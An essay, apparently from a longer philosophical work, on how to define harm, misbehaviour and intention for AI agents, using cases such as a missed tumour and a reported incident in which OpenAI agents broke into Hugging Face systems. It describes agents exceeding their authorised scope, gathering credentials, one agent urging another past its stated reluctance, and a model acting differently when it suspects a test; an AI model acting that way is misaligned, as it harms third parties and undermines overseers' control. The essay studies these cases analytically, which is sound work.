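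Even with an agreed standard, two judges can rank the same models differently. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, the model that GPT-6.1 was meant to follow, reports that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute found the opposite in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out an unsanctioned attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings could be correct, because the institute had switched off OpenAI's usual safeguards and was testing one kind of situation.

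### Hard cases for obedience

A landlord tells a building-management agent to turn off the heating in every flat whose tenant is behind with the rent. It is January, and one of these tenants has a newborn baby. The agent turns the heating off. If bad behaviour means leaving one's authorised scope, the agent has not behaved badly, because it did exactly what the landlord asked.

In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) accepts that an assistant might cause harm simply by following instructions. The model should obey developers and users unless an instruction falls into a category that requires it to refuse or give a safer answer. If the landlord's order falls into such a category, the agent breaks OpenAI's instructions by obeying it, and the definition counts this as bad behaviour, as expected. But the verdict then depends on the list of categories, and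 whoever writes the list has to judge which harms belong on it. If the relevant category were removed, the same conduct would count as good behaviour even though it would leave the baby just as cold.

The opposite case is an agent that disobeys to prevent harm. Suppose a warehouse robot has orders never to leave its aisle, but leaves it to block a forklift rolling towards a worker. By the definition, the robot misbehaved, even though the worker is unhurt.

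A developer might accept this verdict, because someone who relies on an agent's limits cannot also want it to break them whenever it thinks the result will be good. The AI Security Institute's findings support this position. According to Eastern Eye, GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway because it considered the action harmless. The robot and the model both put their own judgement of harm above their instructions, and telling agents to be right is not enough to preserve the robot's habit while removing the model's.

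This is a good argument for counting the rescue as a breach, but a weaker one for calling it bad. We can call the rescue "out of scope", just as we can call the missed tumour a "policy shortfall", and still be glad that the robot left its aisle.

Most instructions don't cover most situations. In the institute's tests, the model also said it went ahead because nobody had explicitly forbidden the action. In some of these tests, though, the instructions stated that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. This rule works for a security exercise with a short list of targets, but it would prevent an ordinary assistant from doing much of its work. Someone who asks an agent to clear her Friday calendar hasn't listed emailing the dentist as a permitted action, but she would be annoyed if the agent didn't do it. She would be more annoyed if it also told her boss that she was going to a job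 interview, which she hadn't explicitly forbidden.

In its account of its approach, OpenAI expects a model to handle such gaps by filling in missing details while carefully controlling its side effects. This brings back the previous difficulty, because somebody has to say which side effects matter. The natural alternative is to ask what the user would have approved if she had thought about it. This is often easy to guess, but when it isn't, the scope depends on a hypothetical question about her wishes that she may not know how to answer herself.

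Instructions can also omit what an agent should do when it cannot complete a task. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the Hugging Face incident, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their improvised message board. OpenAI describes them as difficult tasks "without a safe exit". A person given an impossible job would usually report that, but the agents, which OpenAI had trained to persist, kept looking for another way in.

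Finally, the people who give an agent its instructions may disagree. OpenAI resolves this with a "chain of command", which ranks its own rules first, then the instructions of developers who build on its models, then the user's. Suppose a clinic tells its booking assistant never to mention other clinics, and a patient in pain asks where she could be seen sooner. The ranking can settle this, but it does so because a company decided whose wishes come first. If two flatmates share an agent and want the thermostat at different temperatures, they have equal rank, so the chain of command doesn't settle their disagreement.

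Under this definition, people outside the chain have no direct say in whether an agent misbehaved. Hugging Face objected to the break-in, but it was not one of the agents' principals, the people whose instructions they were supposed to follow. The break-in counts as misbehaviour because OpenAI had not authorised it. If OpenAI had ordered the attack, the agents would have behaved well, even though OpenAI would have wronged Hugging Face. The patient with the missed tumour was in a similar position. The hospital had authorised the system to read his scan, and it did. His family can say that the system malfunctioned and harmed him, but not that it exceeded its scope.

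### What the agent was trying to do

Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's report about the break-in, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and OpenAI had also denied any malicious intent (Fortune, 2026). Neither company disputed what the agents did. Both were describing the agents' purpose, which people usually want to know before they call someone's conduct bad.

Sometimes an act is bad behaviour only because of its purpose. American law forbids "spoofing", which means placing an order to buy or sell while intending to cancel it before anyone can accept. Other traders react to the order, and the spoofer profits from their reaction. Honest traders cancel orders too, so cancelling alone does not show that someone was spoofing. A trading program that learns its own strategy might place and cancel orders in the same pattern as a spoofer, although nobody told it to. A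 regulator can say whether the program was spoofing only if "intending" means something when applied to a program.

Criminal law distinguishes several kinds of intention. *Direct* intent covers a result that a person acts to bring about, including any step needed to reach it. *Indirect* or *oblique* intent covers a side effect that the person knows is almost certain to follow. *Ulterior* intent concerns a further act that the person means to carry out, as when a burglar enters a house to steal. The computer scientist Hal Ashton used the first two kinds in setting out what a definition of intent for algorithms should achieve. He also required the agent to foresee that its action could cause the result.

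*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) takes up Ashton's requirements and proposes a definition of direct intent in three steps. Its main example is Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance. The fire also destroys Alice's car, as Bob knew it would.

In the first step, an agent intends to cause an outcome *o* by an action *a* if guaranteeing that some other action *a′* also caused *o* would make *a′* just as good for the agent. Here, *a* is starting the fire and *a′* is leaving the garage alone. Bob intended to get the money, because leaving the garage alone would suit him at least as well if he were certain to receive the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy Alice's car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

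The second step deals with agents who have several reasons. Suppose Bob also wants to clear the plot for a new building, and either reason alone would be enough for him to burn the garage. If only the money were guaranteed, he would still start the fire to clear the plot, so the money fails the test in the first step. The cleared plot fails for the same reason. Ward and colleagues therefore allow a *set* of outcomes to pass the test together. Bob would not burn the garage if both the money and the cleared plot were guaranteed, so the two pass as a set. They also require that no smaller set would pass, which excludes Alice's car, because adding it to the set makes no difference to what Bob prefers.

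The third step concerns circumstances the agent cannot predict. Suppose that on some nights a storm wrecks the garage before Bob arrives, and the insurer will pay whatever he does. Bob doesn't know whether this is such a night. Ward and colleagues require the set of circumstances, like the set of outcomes, to be as small as possible, so they count Bob as intentionally causing the payment only in circumstances where the insurer would not have paid without his fire.

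The test always uses the agent's own beliefs about what causes what. In another of their examples, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Under the test, Louis did not intend this death, even though he wanted his uncle dead. The test also counts the necessary steps in a plan as intended, so a robot that must avoid being switched off in order to deliver coffee intends to stay on.

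In the Hugging Face case, the test suggests that both companies' statements were right but incomplete. An agent that would have stayed out if its solution were certain to pass did not intend to damage Hugging Face, but it did intend to break in, because that was a step in its plan. Many of the agents already had the correct answers but believed that the scorer would also check how they had found them. OpenAI reports that its scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not improve their scores. It was still intentional, just as a burglar intends to open a safe that turns out to be empty. Other agents seem to have drifted from their own tasks and begun collecting access and credentials for the group, so a guaranteed pass might not have stopped them.

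To call an intention bad, one already needs a view of which outcomes are bad. The definition of harm was supposed to supply that view, and an account of intention cannot replace it. A surgeon intends to cut, and a locksmith may intend to open a door that isn't his, but knowing this is not enough to judge whether either intention is bad.

Bad behaviour also includes much that nobody intends. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, Bob did not intend to destroy Alice's car, and a man who blows up an airliner for the insurance money on its cargo does not intend to kill the passengers. English law allows a jury to find intention in such a case if the deaths were virtually certain and the bomber knew it. But extending the definition to all side effects of this kind would go too far. A father who throws his child from the window of a burning house may know that the fall will break her legs, but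 few people would say he intended to injure her.

A delivery robot that never checks for cyclists can endanger them without having any intentions toward them. If a human driver did the same, lawyers would call it recklessness if he was aware of the risk and negligence if he wasn't. Both terms depend on a standard for how much risk is reasonable, and that standard has to come from outside the robot.

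### Reading motives into machines

Some researchers think that others are too quick to find motives in AI systems. Ward and colleagues cite a warning by Murray Shanahan against describing these systems with words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends", which carry assumptions about human minds. The published reasoning of the Hugging Face agents makes such words tempting. When one agent confirmed that its leaked credentials worked, it wrote "MAJOR BREAKTHROUGH!", which reads like excitement. But the model learned to write from people, including many programmers who type such things when their code finally runs, so the exclamation is poor evidence that anything like excitement led to what followed. With about 1,200 agents to choose from, someone looking for a quotation could probably find support for several different stories about what the agents wanted.

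Tests designed to reveal motives have another weakness, because a model may behave differently if it thinks the situation is a simulation. The AI Security Institute acknowledged that this could have influenced some of its results. It maintained that the model had still failed to follow the evaluation's instructions, a judgement about conduct that did not depend on motive.

Ward and colleagues answer the general objection by making "intends" a testable claim. If we say that an agent broke in to pass an exercise, we are predicting what it would do if it could pass without breaking in. An experimenter can set up that situation and observe the agent without assuming that it has feelings or an inner voice. Ward and colleagues prove that this behavioural test agrees with the definition based on the agent's beliefs, provided that the agent always adapts optimally to such changes. Real agents often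 don't, so a surprising result could mean that the agent had a different aim or merely that it adapted badly. Bellot and colleagues' result about hidden causal models is another reason for this caution.

OpenAI ran an experiment of roughly this kind after the incident. It repeated ExploitGym tasks with the standing instructions and surrounding software that come with its products, and found that the agents' tendency to compromise computer systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. This counts against a fixed desire to break into things, but doesn't show whether the agents no longer had the aim or still had it and gave more weight to their instructions. The objection is convincing when a conclusion rests on one vivid transcript, but much less so when it rests on measuring how often the behaviour occurs under different conditions.

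### Wrongdoing without duties

When a driver carelessly runs over a pedestrian, the driver breaches a duty to take care that corresponds to the pedestrian's right not to be injured. If software was driving instead, and its makers and owner took every reasonable precaution, it seems that nobody has breached a duty unless software has duties. The pedestrian would then have suffered a misfortune, like someone struck by lightning, but would not have been wronged.

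Many people find this hard to accept because the car, unlike lightning, selected its route. One response is to deny that only a duty-bearer can violate a right. Judith Thomson once defended a view on which even a thing without moral agency can do so. Jeff McMahan objected that no moral constraint can apply to a falling boulder or a charging tiger, so neither can violate anyone's rights. Another response is to program the car to act *as if* it had duties. This may well protect pedestrians, but the car could follow rules about them without understanding that it owes them anything. Floridi and Sanders avoid the problem by calling an agent evil whenever its actions cross a chosen threshold, whether or not it has a mind.

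Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, distinguishes two meanings of "moral agent". A *deontic* moral agent's actions can be morally wrong, and a *responsible* moral agent can also deserve blame for them. In ordinary life, an action can be wrong without the person deserving blame. If someone forces Kanav to steal a colleague's dog, the theft is still wrong, but one would hesitate to blame him. Semler thinks that young children are deontic moral agents but not responsible ones. On this view, when Suzie punches a classmate, the punch is wrong, and adults who say so are not just pretending in order to teach her.

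According to Semler, a deontic moral agent must be capable of intentional action and have some grasp of moral concepts. A responsible moral agent must also have moral understanding and be able to respond to moral reasons. A patch of ice that makes someone fall has none of these capacities. Semler points out that people are not making a moral judgement when they say a malfunctioning computer is "doing the wrong thing".

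Semler argues that existing AI systems are not moral agents of either type, because they have no mental states and so cannot act intentionally in the sense that moral wrongdoing requires. Ward and colleagues' definition of intention requires less, so a program can "intend" something in their sense but not in Semler's. If Semler is right, the agents that broke into Hugging Face did nothing morally wrong, although they plainly did something OpenAI had not authorised.

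Someone could challenge this with the agents' own words. One agent wrote that "we should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", paused, and then received a message from another agent telling it to go ahead. The first agent seems to grasp at least one moral concept. Semler could answer that a system can produce the sentence without having the concept, much as it can produce an exclamation without being excited. Semler completed the thesis in January 2025, before these agents existed. Some philosophers hold that having beliefs just is behaving in a way that beliefs best explain, and they would find agents that divide up work and argue about permission harder to dismiss than earlier systems. The transcripts make little difference to anyone who thinks a mental state needs the right kind of internal representation.

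A regulator can assess an agent's conduct before this argument is settled, because whether the agent left its scope, or made somebody worse off than a stated baseline, depends on what it did and on the standard chosen. Deciding whether anyone deserves blame requires asking what they knew, what they could have done and whether they had an excuse. People can answer these questions about the humans involved. OpenAI's technical report records that on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, staff had traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. The company now says that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The staff may have had good reasons at the time. Judging them requires asking what they could have known, which a verdict on the agents' conduct does not settle.

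Compensation can be a separate question from whether anyone behaved badly. Under English law, the keeper of a tiger has to pay for injuries the tiger causes even if he was careful, and the court does not first decide whether the tiger did wrong.

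## Whether the value judgement can be taken out of the definition

A court that makes the tiger's keeper pay compensation still has to decide how much worse off the victim is, and compared with what. Every definition of harm so far has left some comparison of this kind for a person to choose. Perhaps nobody has yet written a good enough definition. But there is also an argument that no definition could avoid the choice:

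1. Anyone who defines harm as a loss needs a baseline from which to measure the loss, and a measure of well-being to measure it with.
2. If non-moral facts alone fix the baseline, the definition gives verdicts that people reject even when they know all the facts.
3. If the baseline is what the person was owed, the definition presupposes an account of what people owe each other.
4. If somebody fixes the baseline by decision, the definition is stipulative, and someone else can decide differently.
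5. Choosing a measure of well-being raises the same difficulties.
6. So anyone who defines harm either accepts verdicts that people reject or makes a value judgement along the way.

### Doing without a baseline

Two definitions already described seem to need no baseline. Seana Shiffrin counts a condition as a harm if it clashes severely with the person's will, and Johansson and Risberg count an event as harmful if it adversely affects someone's well-being. A critic might call the second definition circular, since "adversely affects" could just mean "harms". Johansson and Risberg answer that an analysis should ideally have the same meaning as the term it analyses. They also doubt that the two expressions mean quite the same thing, because a bad revision can adversely affect a poem but nobody can harm a poem.

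This is a fair defence of the definition as philosophy, but a machine that has to calculate harm needs a number. To produce one, someone must choose what to compare the effect with or how severe a clash must be to count, and a severity threshold is also a baseline. So the first step of the argument holds for any definition a machine could apply by calculation, though perhaps not for every philosophical definition.

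### Baselines made only of facts

In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Immerman describes a treatment that slows a patient's decline from a disease without stopping it. If the baseline is how well off the patient was beforehand, the doctor has harmed him, because he is worse off after the treatment than before. Even if we count only the losses someone causes, a passer-by who pushes you out of the path of a car harms you on this baseline if you skin your knee, because she has caused you to be worse off than you were a moment earlier. Immerman thinks, plausibly, that on balance she helped you. He concludes that a baseline has to hold outside factors such as the disease constant, and that this means asking what would have happened otherwise.

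That question raises the problems of Batman's heart attack and the choked philosopher again, and it also leads to stranger results. Johansson and Risberg imagine a practically omniscient being who believes that Robin is in pain exactly when Robin is in pain. The being would have lacked this belief only if Robin had not been in pain. Robin would then have been better off, so on the counterfactual account the belief harmed him.

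In *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, Carlson (2018) adds a case like his four buttons, except that nobody acts. A mechanism picks one of two coins and tosses it. With the first coin, you win $2,000 for heads and $1,000 for tails. With the second, you lose $2,000 for heads and $1,000 for tails. If the first coin lands tails, the natural view is that it would otherwise have landed heads, so the account implies that winning $1,000 harmed you. By the same reasoning, losing $1,000 on the second coin benefited you. As with the buttons, the account favours an outcome that nobody has reason to prefer.

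Melinda Roberts proposes comparing an act with the best thing the agent could have done for the person. Carlson grants that this comparison never counts the better of two acts as harmful and the worse as beneficial, but it can't be applied to coin tosses, which have no agent. It would also make most presents harmful, since the giver could nearly always have spent more.

Immerman's own baseline, in which the agent does nothing to the person, is a careful attempt at a neutral comparison that uses no moral terms. He thinks the standard account goes wrong about Knight because it compares the choking with a dismemberment, which is itself a harm, whereas a baseline should replace the act with something neutral. His minimal explanation of "neutral" is that the agent neither helps nor harms. He admits that this is circular, though he thinks circularity is tolerable in a test for definitions, and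 he offers "doing nothing" as a way out. But he notes that almost everything people do affects others a little, since even breathing uses some of the oxygen in a shared room. "Nothing" therefore has to mean either "virtually nothing", which requires a decision about how much is too little to count, or "nothing that harms or benefits", which is circular again. Immerman leaves both options open.

On this baseline, neglect is not a harm either, so an owner who lets his dog starve does not harm the dog. Immerman accepts that neglect can be very wrong without being a harm, which fits the common view that drowning your niece is worse than ignoring her while she drowns. He even treats a heart that gives out as failing to help its owner rather than harming him. By the same reasoning, a pacemaker that stops pacing does not harm the patient, because it leaves him as he would have been if it had done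 nothing. A medical device regulator could hardly use a definition with that result.

Custom can also supply a factual baseline. Beckers and colleagues use it to set the baseline for an American waiter, who can expect a tip. But in a town where landlords always keep their tenants' deposits, no tenant can expect one back, so a landlord who keeps a deposit harms nobody by a customary baseline.

None of this proves that every factual baseline must fail. A regulator could pick one and accept its odd results, as Hanna does with the golf clubs, but the regulator would have to choose which ones to accept. If she would rather overlook the stopped pacemaker than count a cheap present as a harm, she has decided which mistake matters more, and that is a value judgement even though the baseline she picks contains only facts.

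### Baselines made of what people are owed

Philosophers call a baseline *moralised* if it depends on what someone is owed or entitled to. Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984) similarly brings morality into the definition of harm. For the purposes of criminal law, it counts a setback to a person's interests as a harm only if it also wrongs them. A bakery that loses its customers to a better bakery has suffered a setback, perhaps a ruinous one, but has not been harmed in this sense, because its rival has not wronged it. If the rival burned the shop down, the setback would be wrongful and would count as a harm.

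Under this definition, whether missing the tumour harmed the patient depends on whether the hospital owed the patient a human diagnosis. That is probably the right question, but one has to answer it before applying the definition. A robot ordered to avoid wrongful setbacks must already know which setbacks are wrongful, but its designers had hoped it could learn this from the rule against harm. Feinberg could fairly reply that he was writing for legislators, who have other ways of finding out what rights people have.

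Immerman examines a related baseline that he calls the moral minimum. It says that someone harms you if they leave you worse off than you would have been had they met their obligations and done no more. This gives the right answer for Knight, who was obliged not to choke Phil, and for the neglected dog, whose owner was obliged to feed it. It fails when someone is obliged to do harm. Suppose a dog charges at a toddler, and the parent can stop it only by throwing a rock, which injures the dog. The parent did only what they were obliged to do, so this baseline implies that the rock didn't harm the dog, although it plainly did. People also distinguish harm from obligation in ordinary speech. Immerman points out that a police officer accused of harming someone denies the charge if he says "I didn't do anything to him", but only offers an excuse if he says that he was doing what he was supposed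 to do.

Machines present a further obstacle, because a moral minimum applies only to something that has obligations. If Semler is right that existing AI systems are not moral agents, the baseline has to come from the duties of the people who deploy them.

A regulator could borrow an existing account of what people are owed. Courts already apply standards of medical care, so she could set the baseline at what a reasonably competent clinician would have achieved, and engineers could look it up. But other people wrote those standards and may revise them, so the definition still contains their value judgement. That judgement is better than the one in the hospital's policy document because the people who made it had no stake in this patient's case, though the family can still dispute it.

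### One user and three theories of well-being

Even if people agreed on a baseline, they would still have to agree on a measure of well-being. Suppose that Marta uses an assistant that plans her week, writes her awkward emails, chooses her meals and talks to her in the evenings. After two years she is cheerful and would hate to give it up, but she can't plan a week or write an awkward email without it, and she sees her friends less than she did. Everyone agrees that the baseline is her life without the assistant, and that in that life she would have been more anxious but also more capable and more sociable. Whether the assistant has harmed her depends on how the measure of well-being weighs her mood against her abilities and friendships.

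A hedonist, who thinks that well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, counts only how Marta feels. If two years of easy company feel better than two years of friends and worry, the assistant has benefited her. Her lost skills matter only if losing them makes her feel worse later, for instance if the firm that runs the assistant closes. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the best-known objection to this view. He imagined a machine that would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. He thought most people would refuse to plug in, because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them.

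On a preference theory, Marta's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. She wants to keep the assistant, so it again seems to have benefited her. But two years ago she wanted to become more independent, and by that preference she is worse off. A preference theorist therefore needs a rule about which preferences count. Many choose the preferences Marta would have if she were fully informed and thinking clearly, but those are hard to identify. Richens and colleagues use the affected person's preferences in their formula, which seems to leave the judgement to her. This is much less neutral when the assistant influences what she wants, because it could then lower its own harm score by getting her to want whatever it provides.

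Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. If the list includes friendship, achievement and running one's own life, Marta has lost on all three and gained only pleasure. She is probably worse off, though that depends on the weights and on how the items are described. Marta relied on her glasses, dishwasher and accountant long before she had the assistant, and nobody thinks they harmed her. Whoever writes the list has to explain why writing one's own emails counts as part of running one's own life when doing one's own tax return does not.

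More facts about Marta would not settle this disagreement. An engineer could average the three theories but would have to choose how much weight to give each. However, the value judgement here need not be about right and wrong. Two people might agree about everything the company owes Marta and still disagree about whether her life is going well.

### Moore's open question

The philosopher G. E. Moore described a general form of this difficulty in *Principia Ethica* (1903). If "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether a pleasant thing is good would be the same as asking whether a pleasant thing is pleasant. But people who understand both words can still sensibly argue about whether a pleasant thing is good. Moore thought the same would be true of any definition of "good" in natural terms, roughly the terms that the sciences use. He concluded that goodness is a simple, indefinable property, and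 he called the attempt to define it the naturalistic fallacy.

One can apply the test to harm. A company might define harm as a fall of two points on a weekly mood survey. Marta's score has not fallen, but it still makes sense to ask whether the assistant has harmed her, so the definition does not capture what "harm" means.

William Frankena argued in 1939 that Moore had begged the question. Someone who believes that goodness is pleasure thinks the two words name one property, and treating them that way is a fallacy only if they name different properties. Moore first has to show that they do. His sense that the question is open doesn't show this, because a true definition need not be obvious. A child can know what a circle is and still wonder whether every point on it is the same distance from the centre.

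Other philosophers accept that "good" differs in meaning from any natural term, but deny that this prevents goodness from being a natural property. "Water" and "H₂O" also differ in meaning. People talked about water for thousands of years before chemists discovered that it is a compound of hydrogen and oxygen, and anyone who understood the word "water" could sensibly have asked whether the chemists were right. Johansson and Risberg make the related point that a correct analysis of the concept of water would not reveal what water is made of. From the 1980s, Richard Boyd, Nicholas Sturgeon and David Brink argued that goodness could be a natural property in the same way, so that people would have to discover what it is by investigation.

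If they are right, an engineer can offer her definition of harm as a hypothesis, like an early chemist's account of water. Other people can then show that it is wrong, which they can't do with a stipulation. She can also hope that disputed cases have correct answers, which anyone who scores a machine's ethics against an answer key has to assume.

But on this view she still does not know which property to measure. Chemists could agree that the liquid in a lake was water before they knew its composition, then analyse it and use the resulting theory to decide the doubtful samples. People agree that a broken leg is a harm but disagree about Marta, the golf clubs and the missed tumour, and the clear cases are compatible with too many theories to settle the doubtful ones. A broken leg leaves someone worse off than before, worse off than they would have been, and usually worse off than they were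 entitled to be, so it gives no reason to prefer one baseline to another.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons have questioned the comparison with water. They imagine two planets whose inhabitants use "good" and "right" much as we do. On one planet, these words track whatever produces the best consequences, and on the other they track whatever respects certain duties. It seems that if the two peoples met, they would disagree about what is really right, much as the family and the hospital do. But if moral words worked like "water", the two peoples would have nothing to disagree about, because they would be talking about different things.

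### Words that describe and judge at once

"Good" is a very general word of praise. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams used the term *thick* for ethical concepts with more descriptive content, such as courage, treachery and brutality. Calling an act treacherous both describes it as a betrayal of trust and condemns it.

"Harm" also looks thick, since it describes a loss and presents it as bad *for someone*. One can say without contradiction that the parent who threw the rock did harm and was right to do it, so the word's judgement is probably about well-being rather than wrongdoing. This fits Bradley's criterion that a definition of harm should not presuppose that harming is wrong.

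Philosophers disagree about whether a programmer could keep the descriptive part of a word like "harm" and leave out the judgement. R. M. Hare thought that such words combine a description with a separate element of approval or disapproval. If so, one could in principle remove the attitude and keep a neutral description that covers the same cases. John McDowell doubted this. Suppose an anthropologist tries to learn which acts a community calls brave without seeing what its members admire in them. She could list every act they have called brave so far and still be unable to predict what they will say about the next one, because the acts may have nothing in common that an outsider could recognise. If "harm" works like this, any list of harmful effects will eventually fail on a new case. If Hare is right, a long enough list would be sufficient, although whoever wrote it would still have to check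 it against their own sense of what is bad.

W. B. Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) concerns words whose proper use people never stop arguing about, such as art, democracy and social justice. People who use such a word agree that it names something valuable, but that thing has several parts, which they rank differently. Gallie thought these disputes could be reasonable even though no argument would end them.

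Harm has some of these features. Pain, lost abilities and lost years all contribute to it, and people rank them differently. Its boundaries have also moved, and courts now discuss psychological harms that earlier judges would hardly have recognised. But Gallie's account was meant for achievements, and it fits them better than it fits injuries. There is no long-running debate about whether a broken leg is a harm. People argue mostly about borderline cases, so a definition can get a great many cases right before it has to settle a disputed one.

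### Whether disapproval changes what people count as harm

The case against factual baselines relies on people's judgements about examples. Bradley warned that moral disapproval may distort these judgements, and psychologists have tested several versions of this idea.

*Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (Ames and Fiske, 2013) describes an experiment in which people overestimated losses that had been caused deliberately. Volunteers read about farmers who had lost money, either in a natural disaster or because a landowner had cheated them, and then added up the same list of losses, which came to $2,862. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Budgets and Biases*, volunteers who had read about the disaster gave an average total of $2,753, while those who had read about the landowner gave about $5,100, nearly 80% too much. The overestimate persisted when the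 researchers offered incentives for accuracy. The Association's *Intent to Harm* reports that it also persisted when volunteers could enter punitive damages separately, so they were not simply using the total to punish the landowner.

In *No Child Left Alone* (2016), Ashley Thomas, Kyle Stanford and Barbara Sarnecka report a similar effect on judgements of danger. Participants read about a child who spent less than an hour alone, such as an eight-year-old reading in a coffee shop for 45 minutes. Within each story, only the reason for the mother's absence changed. A car had knocked her unconscious, or she had gone to work, to volunteer, to relax or to meet a lover. According to UC Irvine's *Why are we so afraid to leave children alone?* (2016), the 1,328 participants rated the child's danger at 6.99 out of 10 on average. They saw more danger when the mother had left on purpose, and most when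 she was meeting a lover. If anything, a planned absence is safer, because the mother can leave the child a phone or go over the rules. The researchers expected the effect to shrink when participants could also say whether the mother had done wrong, but it grew.

In *Moral Judgments Impact Perceived Risks From COVID-19 Exposure*, O'Connor, Relihan and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on 841 people in the United States, after registering their main predictions. In one of six stories, Joe gets stuck in a lift for 25 minutes with five strangers. In one version he is on his way to reset an elderly neighbour's circuit breaker because her flat is getting dangerously hot, and in another he is on his way to buy cocaine. Across the stories, participants rated the risk of infection higher when the person's reason was immoral, but only by 0.11 of a standard deviation, so the two sets of ratings overlap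 almost completely. Participants who judged an act more immoral also tended to rate it as riskier, but we can't tell from this correlation alone which judgement came first, since taking a greater risk may itself seem more immoral.

Both of these studies measured risk, which is only part of what people mean by harm. Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla, in *Anger, disgust and presumption of harm in reaction to taboo breaking behaviours*, asked about harm more directly. They described taboo acts as harmless and involving nobody else, but participants still presumed that the acts harmed others. Participants' anger predicted this presumption, but not their disgust. In two further experiments, participants presumed symbolic harm only when they had no second mental task, which suggests that they worked out the harm after condemning the act. Punishment may have a similar influence. People who decide on a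 punishment consider how much harm the offender did, and Bregant, Caruso and Shaw (2019) report that people also infer harm from punishment.

Other psychologists emphasise the opposite direction, from perceived harm to moral judgement. According to *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, an act seems immoral to the extent that people intuitively perceive an agent intentionally damaging a vulnerable victim. *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* (2025) defends a related view and cites a meta-analysis in which making people feel disgust, for example with a bad smell, did not make their moral judgements harsher. On this view, someone who condemns a supposedly harmless taboo act may perceive harm even though the experimenter has stipulated that there is none. Influence could run in both directions, but the two are hard to separate when participants are asked about "harm", because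 some may use the word to mean "wrong". The experiment about the farmers is better evidence because a sum of money is not ambiguous in this way.

Bradley's warning therefore has some support, and we should be less confident about verdicts on villains such as Knight and the Joker. But factual baselines also lead to odd verdicts about Batman's heart attack, the coin toss and the stopped pacemaker, for which nobody is to blame, so disapproval can't be the only reason people reject these baselines.

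### The case for stating the values openly

A definition of harm may be good enough even if defining harm always requires a value judgement. Many countries limit how much alcohol a driver may have in their blood. Legislators chose the limit partly by weighing road deaths against people's freedom to drink, so laboratory work alone could not have determined it. But police can measure whether a driver is over the limit, and campaigners who want it lowered can propose a specific number.

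A definition of harm could have stated parameters of the same kind, such as the default utility that Beckers and colleagues use. Suppose that 1,000 patients have operable tumours. Doctors working alone would find 900 of the tumours. The hospital's system finds 950, including 70 that the doctors would have missed. It therefore misses 20 that they would have found, and another 30 that they would have missed too. The number of patients whom the system harms depends on the baseline:

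| Baseline | Patients whom the system harms |
|---|---|
| The system's usual performance | 0 |
| A diagnosis by doctors alone | 20 |
| A perfect diagnosis | 50 |

An inspector can calculate every row without taking sides. Anyone who objects to the figure of 20 has to specify whether they dispute the data or the baseline. The same data also show that if the hospital went back to using doctors alone, as the family prefers, it would find the 20 tumours but miss the 70.

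Stating the parameters also shows where the dispute doesn't matter. If a fault made the system discard half its scans, that would harm patients on every baseline in the table, so a regulator could forbid the fault without choosing a baseline. Refusing to define harm would not remove the value judgement. An engineer who trains a system without a definition still rewards some outcomes and penalises others, but others can't inspect the baseline she had in mind.

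This is a strong case, but it depends on what people call the result. A hospital that advertises "0 harms" based on the first row will mislead anyone who has not read the definition. "0 patients worse off than under the system's usual performance" would be harder to misunderstand.

It also matters when people set the parameters. The hospital could write its policy document to help its case in the lawsuit. If a regulator publishes a baseline before the system reads its first scan, neither side knows whom it will favour. But someone who can reset the baseline for every case, as both groups of computer scientists did in their examples, can make the definition give almost any verdict. A general rule for choosing baselines would remedy this, but if McDowell is right about words like "harm", a machine's designers may be unable to write one down.

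## Learning what is harmful from human judgements

People can often tell which of two answers is more harmful, even if nobody can write down a rule for choosing baselines. Engineers could therefore collect many of these judgements and train a system to reproduce them, without first defining harm. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how the AI company Anthropic did this with early language models. They expected human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. Their stated goal was "not to define or prescribe" what "helpful" and "harmless" mean.

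Their method had three stages:

1. A worker typed a message to an assistant, which offered two replies, and the worker chose one. To collect judgements about harm, Anthropic asked workers to provoke bad behaviour and choose the *more harmful* reply.
2. Engineers used these choices to train a second system, called a preference model, which reads a conversation and a reply and gives the reply a score.
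3. The assistant produced many new replies, the preference model scored them, and further training made high-scoring replies more likely.

If one reply scores Δ points more than another, the preference model predicts that a worker will prefer it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. During training, engineers adjust the model until it gives high probabilities to the choices that workers made.

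Nobody has to state a baseline or a theory of well-being at any stage. But the score reflects how reliably people would choose one reply over another, not how much harm a reply does, and people can agree about trivial differences as readily as about serious ones. Suppose that 95% of workers think a reply containing a swear word is worse than the same reply without it, and 95% think a recipe for poison is worse than a refusal. The scores differ by about 3 points in both cases. Workers could have corrected this by comparing the recipe with the swear word, but they only compared replies to the same message. Bai and colleagues let workers indicate how strongly they preferred a reply, but used this information only to drop the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight.

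A comparison also has no zero point separating harmful replies from harmless ones. A worker who sees two harmless replies, or two appalling ones, still chooses the worse one. The other reply serves as the baseline, so the data show only which replies are worse than others.

### What Anthropic told its workers

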